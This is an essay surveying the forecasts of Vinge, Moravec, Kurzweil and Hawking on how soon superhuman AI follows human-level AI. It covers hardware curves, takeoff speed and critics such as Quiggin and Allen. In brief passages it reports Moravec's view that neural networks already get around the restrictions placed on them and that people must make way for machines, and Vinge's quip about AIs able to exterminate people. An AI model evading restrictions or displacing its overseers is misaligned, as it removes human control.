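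Vinge offered three long-run scenarios in which human-level AI never arrives: a nuclear war, a golden age with a smaller and contented population, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age. They don't help estimate the time between human-level and superhuman AI, but they do show how much he based on the assumption that software is hard to write. That assumption is his reason both for expecting spare computing power and a sudden takeoff and for fearing that there will be no takeoff at all.

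After the talk, his host asked how long AIs would remain in the dangerous period of being clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them around. Vinge said, "About four hours." It is hard to know how seriously he meant it, and this estimate, too, starts from machines that are already extremely capable.

### Worms, early humans and the Cambrian explosion

Vinge made his last substantial statement on speed in *Signs of the singularity*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008. The relevant passage appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. This time the breakthrough comes from deliberate research. A group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment finally succeeds, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

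He gave two reasons for thinking this possible. One was the speed of malicious software such as Slammer, a worm that reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. Slammer shows how quickly a finished program can spread, but it was small enough to fit in a single packet of data, and it did not improve as it spread. No worm has designed its own successor, as a machine mind might have to.

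Vinge's other reason was an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals, because early humans could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other species. Hanson had objected to this analogy ten years before, and Vinge did not answer the objection in the passage.

Two years later, in notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) wrote that he had come to think the present might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades". He was describing the spread of many kinds of mind, not the gap between the first human-level machine and the first superhuman one, so he had not necessarily given up on a hard takeoff. Still, decades is a much slower pace than hours, and he added that people and their near-term enhancements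 could keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

In the same notes he stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had been less exact with *Wired*, telling Kelly that it would happen within fifty years if his ideas were right. As of December 2026, four years of the 1993 range remained. If superhuman AI arrives in that time, Vinge will have been right about the date. People would have to agree on when the first human-level AI appeared to judge whether he was also right about "shortly thereafter".

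## Hans Moravec: a rising curve that does not stop at the human level

Vinge counted Hans Moravec among the people who expected a soft takeoff. This may seem odd, because Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* looked ahead to a time when cultural change would have "swept away" humanity and its own machines would have taken its place (quoted in organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*). *Robot* (1999) extended the forecast until everything had become an expanding sphere of pure computation. Moravec reached these conclusions by plotting how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, then extending the curve past the power of a human brain. Ray Kurzweil later borrowed the curve.

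### The brain in MIPS

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated the brain's power in the same unit, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. He calculated as follows.

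1. A human retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue does as much computing for its size, matching a whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

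The third step is the least reliable. By the paper's figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so comparing neuron counts instead of volumes would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 1 million MIPS. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as quickly as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were about equal. But Moravec gave no separate reason for choosing a thirtieth, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded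 just as plausible.

Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, rather than simulations of individual neurons. His estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to imitate a cell that can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in that second.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power matters less for the interval between human-level and superhuman AI than for the date human-level AI arrives. If computers double in power every one or two years, a hundredfold error moves the date when hardware matches the brain's power by roughly seven to thirteen years, and it moves the date when hardware has a thousand times that power by the same amount. The time between those two dates depends only on how quickly computers improve.

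### What *Mind Children* predicted

People often misquote the 1988 forecast. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, gives its date as 2028, described in one place as the year computers match the brain's processing power and in another as the year AI reaches humanlike abilities. In the book, Moravec predicted that 10 trillion operations per second, then his estimate of the brain's power, would be available in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030.

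Both dates are for hardware. Moravec was much vaguer about the machines themselves, writing that they would become as complex as people "within the next century, and eventually" turn into something beyond everything we know. He didn't say how many years "eventually" meant, so the book's dates don't give an interval between human-level and superhuman AI.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained how his predicted dates had changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain's power at 1 trillion operations per second by comparing its switching operations with those of computer circuits. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that figure in about ten years by connecting a million small computers. By the end of the 1970s it was clear nobody would pay for this, and he allowed about 20 years for a supercomputer to reach it, if people worked as hard on it as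 they did in the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely.

So he worked out when an ordinary buyer could afford the machine. The retina method had raised his estimate to 10 trillion operations, and he recalled predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach this by about 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he raised the estimate again, to 100 trillion, but he still expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030, because computing costs had started to fall faster. The early postponements therefore had more to do with the price of computers than with any discovery about minds.

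The supercomputer prediction came true early. Several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Apple computers for about six million dollars. None of these machines was available for robotics, so they did not test whether 10 trillion operations per second was enough for a human-level machine. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list the essayist Gwern drew up in 2026 with an AI model's help, calls the personal computer prediction "remarkably accurate".

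### Four generations of robots

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described how he expected robots to advance from the level of a lizard to that of a person. The article gives dates for only the first and last generations, so the dates for the middle two come from *Robot*.

| Generation | Expected by | Computing power | Comparable animal | Main new ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
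| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearsing a task in simulation first |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstract reasoning and generalisation |

A second-generation robot would learn slowly, by repeating a job and favouring whatever had earned it a positive signal, such as finishing quickly. A third-generation robot would learn much faster because it could practise in a simulated world that included objects, customs and its owner's feelings. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, it might reply that its owner liked candlelit dinners and it liked to please its owner. The fourth generation would combine this simulation with reasoning programs descended from the theorem provers and expert systems of the 1990s. Reasoning came last in this scheme because seeing and moving are harder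 for computers than logic, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec expected sales to pay for each step. Robot vacuum cleaners would create a mass market. That market would attract competitors and investment, which would produce more capable robots that sold in larger numbers.

Moravec's schedule is fairly cautious about hardware. To go from 5,000 MIPS to 100 million in thirty years, computers would have to double in power about every two years, but he reported that they had doubled every year during the 1990s. He calculated that a typical personal computer of 1999 needed to become a million times more powerful to perform like a brain. Yearly doubling would have achieved that by 2019, but he allowed 30 or 40 years.

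### After 2040

In *Mind Children*, machines take over the work of design. *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises the argument. People can design AI, so a human-level AI can too, and it will start to improve itself. The curve keeps rising without slowing until it seems silly to compare the machines with people, much as nobody would describe humans as super-intelligent mice. In Moravec's account this process starts at the human level, whereas Good thought it required a machine far beyond any person.

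In 1999, Moravec described in more detail how the work would be organised. Factories would make "fully educated robot scientists" who worked cheaply and became more effective over time. Companies would operate without human employees or investors, and people's most important remaining job would be to help write the laws governing those companies.

Two of Moravec's dates imply an interval of less than ten years, though he did not forecast it directly. He expected robots to match people by 2040 and to surpass them "well before 2050". Educating the robots would presumably take some of that time, since he was sure that properly educated fourth-generation robots would outperform people at everything. He also expected that robots would have discovered most of the scientific knowledge that existed in 2050. If they started around 2040, they would have to discover more in a decade than people had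 in all of history.

The hardware schedule implies a similar period. If computing power kept doubling every two years or so, a robot built in 2050 would have nearly thirty times the computing power of a human brain, a larger increase than the twentyfold one from monkey to human. Moravec remarked that robots were retracing the evolution of human intelligence about ten million times as fast. At that rate, another decade of robot development would match 100 million years of evolution.

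MIPS are a poor guide to the first stage of progress beyond the human level, though. An ordinary person's brain is about the same size as a genius's, so Moravec's scale puts them at the same point, and we can't use his curve to estimate how long a machine would take to get from one to the other.

An interval of several years is a soft takeoff by Vinge's definition, even if the end state is extreme. Moravec usually described the change as a succession of generations. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*), he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. In *Mind Children*, people benefit from the machines' work for a time, and "sooner or later" the machines go their own way. This is hard to reconcile with a transition of a few days.

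Would robots that design themselves make it faster? Handley describes the process as one that speeds up once machines can improve their own design. Moravec thought that computers were already speeding up the design of computers in the 1990s. Powerful workstations had replaced designers' drawing boards, and the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market had fallen from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. The power of new computers had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He suspected that the doubling time would shrink further. (Hanson saw no such acceleration when he wrote in the same year, but he was counting components on a chip, while Moravec was measuring how much computing $1,000 would buy.)

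If the doubling time kept halving every twenty years, it would be about three months by 2040, and a thousandfold gain would then take about two and a half years. This is still much slower than Vinge's 100 hours. Moravec's curve can become much steeper and still produce a soft takeoff, because each doubling requires somebody to design, manufacture and sell new computers.

Moravec's account of how robots learn is harder to reconcile with a soft takeoff. He pointed out in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, while what one robot learns can be copied into any number of others. He therefore expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training. If so, when the first human-level robot left the factory, the factory's owners would already have a computer with 1,000 times the power needed for human-level intelligence. This is the same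 kind of head start that late software would give them in Vinge's account.

Moravec had an economic reason for expecting AI to arrive in cheap machines. The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but he thought nobody would tie one up to make a single artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost. That explains why nobody would rush to build a human-level machine on expensive hardware. It does not explain why they would hesitate to build a superhuman one, since no amount of hiring would provide a substitute. Companies have also proved much more willing to pay than he expected, as the "multi-billion dollar GPU boom" mentioned in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* suggests. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI.)

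His dates create a similar problem. In the 1998 paper he expected cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s, but not human-level robots until 2040. In the ten to twenty years between, computers would become far more powerful than the robots needed, and Vinge expected a sudden takeoff under those conditions. Yet Moravec assumed his robots of 2040 would have only the 100 million MIPS of a human brain. A soft takeoff is still the best reading of what he wrote, but it depends on the robots having no computing power to spare.

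### Hardware without software

The usual objection to Moravec is that a powerful computer does nothing intelligent until someone writes the program. His doctoral adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, held a strong version of this view. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, which was ten million times too slow by Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children*.

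Moravec replied that AI programs had improved at the pace at which researchers got faster computers. His evidence came mainly from thirty years of computer vision:

- At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line.
- At 10 MIPS, it could track complex patches of grey, as early self-driving vans did.
- At 100 MIPS, it could follow a road.
- At 1,000 MIPS, it could get a rough sense of a three-dimensional space.
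- At 10,000 MIPS, it could find objects in clutter. Programs had already done this on 10-MIPS machines, but they took about an hour.

Programs that read printed text followed the same pattern. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and used features that programmers specified by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec also noted that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades, which would explain why their robots had made so little progress.

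The figures are approximate. In 1998 Moravec cited the long road trips of Navlab, a series of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, as evidence of what 100 MIPS could do. A year later he wrote that the Navlab vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995, steering itself more than 95 percent of the time, had used a 25-MIPS laptop.

The pattern is good evidence that these programs could not have worked well much earlier. It is weaker evidence that software always appears soon after the hardware, because Moravec chose tasks that researchers had managed to solve. He also expected the software to take a lot of work, and wrote that building the simulators for third-generation robots would require thousands of programmers, as well as robots to gather experience.

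Moravec said his view that computing power was enough would be proved wrong if robots still could not acquire some human or animal skill when their computers matched the whole brain. He saw no sign of such a skill in 1999, but computers then were only a match for insects, so there was little chance of finding one.

The objection affects the interval as well as the arrival date. Below the human level, Moravec could compare his machines with flies, guppies and monkeys, knowing that a brain of each size could do what the animal did, but there are no such examples above it. If performance keeps following computing power, superhuman AI comes a few doublings after human-level AI. If further progress needs new ideas, the wait depends on how quickly the robot scientists can think of them, which can't be predicted from the hardware curve.

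### The 2026 interview

A few years after *Robot*, Moravec tired of travelling around to persuade people. He stopped publishing and giving talks, and concentrated on his industrial robot company, Seegrid. In April 2026 he agreed to talk to a journalist from *New York* magazine. He was 77 and retired, and a muscle-weakening disease largely confined him to a reclining chair. He spent much of the day discussing nuclear power, starships and the future of AI with ChatGPT.

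Accounts of the interview differ on how he judged his forecast. He thought AI was broadly on track and the rest would not take long, according to Huxiu, or that it was advancing even faster than expected, according to Handley. Both remarks are about when machines will overtake people, and neither account includes an estimate of how long human-level AI would last before something stronger replaced it.

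Moravec had been surprised that neural networks worked. These programs consist of many simple connected units and acquire their abilities by adjusting the connections as they process data. Geoffrey Hinton had developed the modern form in the 1980s on Moravec's corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec had not taken it seriously. He had thought that researchers were imitating the appearance of a brain without understanding it, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and hope that aeroplanes will land. He expected advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers had designed for particular abilities.

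This surprise partly supports him. If programs can acquire abilities from data and computing power, software need not lag so far behind hardware, and there is less reason to expect a large surplus of computing power when human-level AI arrives. But abilities have not arrived in the order he planned. In 1999 he expected robots to vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish by 2010, yet he told the interviewer that his current robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. Meanwhile, language models write computer programs and reason well without ever having had a lizard's or a monkey's skills. In Moravec's scheme, the ability to design better machines comes last, with the fourth generation. If it comes earlier, machines could speed up AI research before any of them matches an ordinary person in every ability, and some of the acceleration he expected after 2040 would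 happen before human-level AI.

Neural networks also changed Moravec's mind about control. He once believed that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and write it into the modules. According to Huxiu, he no longer thinks this will work very well, because nobody writes a network's motives directly and networks already get around the restrictions people place on them. A soft takeoff would still give people years to write laws for robot companies, as he proposed in 1999, but people could be much less sure that the machines would be disposed to obey those laws. Moravec told the interviewer that people will have to make way for the machines in any case.

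## Ray Kurzweil: human level in 2029, the Singularity in 2045

Kurzweil adopted Moravec's curve and expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he predicted that by 2029 computers would "match and then quickly exceed" people in the areas where people were still ahead. The 16-year gap between his two dates is compatible with this prediction because he doesn't use "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman AI.

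In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is vaguer than the term's earlier meaning. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to arrive before the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, he wrote that the first superhuman AI would probably arrive in less time than had passed since his previous book, which came out in 2012. That would put it before about 2036. In the same passage, which Hawkins quotes in *The many and the singularity*, Kurzweil expected babies born in 2024 to be just finishing college when the Singularity happened. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, these dates imply that superhuman AI would follow within about seven years, and possibly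 much sooner.

### What is quick and what takes until 2045

Kurzweil wrote in *So what is the singularity?* (2005) that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then "soar past it". He expected this because computers already have abilities people lack. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he pointed out that a computer can remember billions of facts without error, search them in a fraction of a second and pass on what it has learned to other computers, whereas a person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge into a friend's brain. A machine that caught up with people in the things they still did better would keep all these advantages, so it would immediately be ahead overall.

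He also expected the software to arrive after the hardware. A blog post, *Thoughts on 'The Singularity'* (2005), quotes his prediction that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain by 2020, but that the software would take until around 2030. In the 1999 book he had expected $1,000 to buy the power of a thousand brains by 2029. Vinge thought this kind of spare computing power would make the change abrupt.

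The price of computing has not fallen that fast. David Honigmann, who reviewed *The Singularity Is Nearer* for *The Spectator*, wrote that a dollar now buys about 48 billion computations per second, or 48 trillion for $1,000. That is about half Moravec's estimate for one brain and a two-hundredth of the figure Kurzweil used in 2005. AI companies can spend far more than $1,000, so there may still be a surplus when human-level AI arrives, but it will be in data centres rather than on people's desks.

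In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explained why he did not expect an immediate runaway. He accepted that machines could improve their own design, each version faster than the last, but thought the first human-level machines would not be capable of it. He compared them to a hundred people taken from a shopping mall and told to improve human intelligence. Those people would make little progress, even if they could think faster and remember more, while a hundred suitably trained scientists and engineers would do better. The machine he expected in 2029 would be able to pass for a person in conversation, but computers would then need time to master the necessary skills and knowledge. He called the years after 2029 an "era of consolidation", though he still expected rapid gains during them.

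This is a better answer to Vinge's "shortly thereafter" than most of his critics gave in 1998, but it holds only if the machine of 2029 has roughly the abilities of an ordinary person. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". That includes whatever the hundred scientists can do, so such a machine could start work on its successor at once. It would also match the most capable person in every field, so it would already be close to superhuman, and the first machine to match an ordinary person would have appeared some time before 2029.

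The date of 2045 came from a calculation about the world's total computing power. In 2005 Kurzweil reasoned roughly as follows.

1. A brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people together perform about 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. If the world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, it will add 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the power of all those brains.

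Kurzweil thought the computing power added each year would equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s. He didn't count this as the Singularity, because it would not yet have expanded human intelligence very much. His threshold of a billion times all human intelligence is rather arbitrary, though, and a different choice would have given a different year.

Merging people with machines would also take time. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes microscopic robots that connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers that supply extra simulated neurons. Somebody would have to invent the robots, test them on patients and persuade people to accept them, and faster chips would speed up only part of that work. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he now advises Subsense, which is developing a less ambitious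 device, a brain-computer interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery. If merging took until 2070, Kurzweil's Singularity would be late, but a separate machine could still have surpassed people decades earlier.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, as engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He concluded that both the rate of progress and its "returns", such as speed or power for a given cost, increase exponentially. In the second loop, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth rises. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors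 replaced vacuum tubes.

His best evidence was from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, which fits the claim about a rising rate. Later growth doesn't fit it, because it was still exponential but slower than in 2001. Honigmann's figures are 12 million computations per second for a dollar in 2005 and 48 billion at the time of his review, or one doubling about every 19 months. Kurzweil himself gave about 16 months in the 2024 book.

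Kurzweil applied the law to technology in general, and even to biological evolution. He thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. We can reproduce this figure by treating each decade as running entirely at its final rate, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on. (Smooth doubling would give about 15,000.) But progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil looked at the time between major changes such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and anyone who makes such a list is likely to remember more of the recent ones.

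The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, thought that technological change outside computing and the internet had become very slow. He could download many other books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day.

Neither of Kurzweil's loops requires an AI that redesigns itself. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a particular machine, whereas Kurzweil's loops operate across whole industries and, by his account, have been running since the first tools. Human-level AI would add to a process already under way, so he could expect it in 2029 without expecting a sudden jump in the curve.

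Later in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described something more like Good's explosion. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than the scientists of his own day, so that a year for them would be like a millennium. They would invent ways to become even more intelligent, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. But these scientists have "primarily nonbiological brains", so they seem to be enhanced people. Kurzweil was also describing the Singularity itself rather than the years just after 2029.

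Kurzweil measured his trends while people did the research. If machines do most of it after 2029, there is no obvious reason for the old rate of progress to continue. Millions of copies of AI researchers might increase it, or the remaining problems might be so hard that it falls anyway.

He also described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, although he acknowledged that growth would remain finite. An exponential curve has no such phase, because the point where it appears to bend upwards depends on the scale of the graph. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil said that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult for an outside observer to see past, rather than a point of infinity. This comparison is clearer, but it doesn't provide a date for the Singularity either.

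### A millionfold in sixteen years

Kurzweil now tends to use a smaller number than a billion. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that once people had fully merged with AI by 2045, their intelligence would "expand a millionfold". *The Singularity Is Nearer* instead says that merging will give people millions of times the computing power of their biology. A person with a million times the computing power would not necessarily be a million times as intelligent, and it is unclear what a millionfold increase in intelligence would mean.

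A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. To get there by 2045, starting from the power of one brain in 2029, each doubling has to take a little under ten months. Kurzweil once expected roughly this rate. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that he had underestimated the brain's complexity. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by 9 years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26 years. These figures imply a doubling every ten or eleven months. He meant to show that errors about the brain hardly matter, but the same arithmetic puts a millionfold gain 17 years after human-level AI, close to the 16-year gap between his two dates.

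At 16 months per doubling, computing power would double only 12 times in the sixteen years from 2029 to 2045, an increase of about 4,000 times, and a millionfold increase would take until about 2055. The total is closer to a millionfold if the count starts in 2020, when Kurzweil had expected $1,000 of computing to match a brain. Twenty-five years of growth at the same 16-month rate would bring an increase of about 440,000 times. But computing power would already have grown a hundredfold by 2029, before any machine had reached the human level.

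Companies can also buy more computers. Honigmann cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI improves by a factor of just over four every year, enough for a millionfold gain in ten years. Epoch was measuring the computing used to train leading models, and much of the growth came from higher spending. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every 16 months, a millionfold gain in ten years would require spending to rise about 5,500-fold, for example from $1 billion to $5.5 trillion for a single project. Better algorithms could reduce the spending needed, but probably nobody can say by how much.

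Going from a billion to a million removes ten doublings, which would take more than 13 years at the 2024 rate, yet Kurzweil kept the year at 2045. It is therefore hard to treat 2045 as a calculation that he updates when the data change.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Researchers have only begun to learn how the brain works, so gaining enough understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

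Allen and Greaves expected what they called the complexity brake to prevent that acceleration. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to get further, and their theories become more complicated, so progress tends to slow down. They were arguing about when human-level AI would arrive, but the argument could also apply to the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. A human-level machine trying to design a better mind would start with the problems that had been too hard for people.

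Kurzweil complained in his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He then argued that there was less to understand than Allen supposed. After compression, the design information in the human genome comes to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of it for the brain, and much of the brain repeats the same patterns of wiring. He also disputed that software improves slowly. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

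The genome argument is weaker than the numbers make it look, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and the genome needs cells to read it and years of growth and learning to produce an adult mind. The planning problem is a good counterexample to the idea that software always lags behind hardware, but it is only one kind of problem. People could also state it exactly, so they could tell at once whether a new algorithm was better. There is no such simple test for Minsky's general-purpose program.

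Since 2011, researchers have gone much further by building AI from scratch than Allen and Greaves expected. They trained large networks on text and other data without first working out how the brain does the same things, and they still only partly understand those networks. This undermines the claim that human-level AI has to wait for neuroscience, but it doesn't settle whether improvements become harder to find above the human level.

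### Cheap computing and what people do with it

Quiggin's main criticism in 2005 concerned what faster computers would do to the economy. He found Moore's law the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously, and calculated that a doubling every two years would make computers a thousand times better in twenty years. He thought computers might then do mostly the same things as before, very fast and for almost nothing, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Or digital technology might take over more and more kinds of work, which would then improve as fast as computers did. This had already happened in communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades before technical progress jumped to 70 percent a year around 1990.

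Quiggin thought the outcome depended on the *elasticity of demand* for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much computing, they spend more on it in total and its share of the economy grows. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks. Growth continues at the familiar 3 percent or so a year only if they buy almost exactly twice as much, a balance he called a knife-edge. He judged that the elasticity so far was a bit greater than one, "but not a lot".

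Kurzweil's second loop depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, because it requires spending on computing to rise as prices fall. *The Singularity Is Near* reports that the number of bits of memory manufacturers shipped had doubled every 1.1 years while the cost of a bit halved every 1.5 years, and that the semiconductor industry's revenue had grown by 18 percent a year between 1958 and 2002. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of about 1.4. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the extra demand came from rising incomes rather than cheaper chips.

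In the 2024 book, Kurzweil added that economic statistics miss much of the value of digital technology, because a service like Wikipedia is free and adds almost nothing to measured output. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that computers have done little good, but it doesn't support the second loop much, because a free encyclopedia doesn't pay for new chip factories.

Quiggin also suggested that many problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing. If intelligence is like this, 20 doublings bring 20 equal steps, much as in Vinge's suggestion that software improves only as the logarithm of hardware. Twenty steps might still be enough to go from an ordinary person to well beyond the most capable one, but that depends on the size of each step, which Kurzweil's curve doesn't show.

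Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* and in November 2026 as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In the November introduction he applied it to the AI boom. Demand was growing fast as AI became cheaper, but he found it a bit more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, though he said no one could tell for sure. Even if he is right about the economy, the interval between human-level and superhuman AI could still be short, because coding and mathematics are a large part of AI research. Machines might quickly get better at designing their successors while most other businesses changed little.

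### The dates in 2026

Kurzweil has not changed either date. He repeated 2045 in the October 2025 lecture, and in September 2026 ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his decades-old forecast of milestones in 2029 and 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, he gave no dates. He described AI as something people had created and a way of "expanding who we are", and said the expansion would be exponential.

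Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the 2029 date to a 1999 prediction that human-level AI would come once computers could perform a trillion operations per second. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary graphics cards passed that speed around 2008 and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's processing speed was 20,000 times higher.

Kurzweil's Singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now, so his forecast doesn't fit the comparison in Quiggin's October subtitle between superhuman AI and fusion power, which is always 20 years away. He fixed the dates for human-level AI and the Singularity separately, so the sixteen years between them aren't really a forecast of how long it would take to get from one to the other. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, his calculation from total computing power would still give a date in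 the mid-2040s, and the gap would grow to eighteen years even though AI had progressed faster than he expected.

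## Stephen Hawking: redesign at an ever-increasing rate

Unlike Kurzweil, Stephen Hawking never put a number of years on the step from human-level to superhuman AI. He returned to the subject of self-designing machines in lectures, interviews and articles from 1996 until he died in 2018, often reusing whole sentences. He made three claims:

- The laws of physics do not prevent a machine from being more intelligent than a person.
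- An AI that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself without their help.
- Biological evolution is too slow for people to keep up.

Of these claims, only the one about self-improvement concerns how fast machines would get better, and Hawking usually hedged it, though the claims together sound like a forecast of a hard takeoff.

### One bit a year

Hawking worked out how slow evolution is before he said much about AI. In *Life in the Universe*, a public lecture, Hawking (1996) estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits in the several million years since humans developed from apes. That is about one bit per year (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Publishers were bringing out about 50,000 new books a year in English, containing around a hundred billion bits. He called most of this garbage, but thought useful information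 still accumulated at least millions of times faster in books than in DNA.

He then predicted that people would redesign their own genes and create a race of beings "improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate". He used almost the same phrase about AI eighteen years later, but at the time he said only that mechanical life "could also be self-designing".

Hawking said more about machines in *Science in the Next Millennium*, a lecture at the White House in March 1998. He reasoned that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently. Such computers could "presumably design computers that have even greater complexity and intelligence". Computers in 1998 were less complex than an earthworm's brain, but he expected Moore's law to continue until computers were about as complex as a human brain.

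Much of Hawking's lecture was about why exponential growth has to stop, and he said that this applied to computers too. He did not say that their doubling would continue past the human level. If it ended near that level, any further acceleration would have to come from machines doing the design work themselves. Hawking expected little of this in the next hundred years.

### Eighteen months and eighteen years

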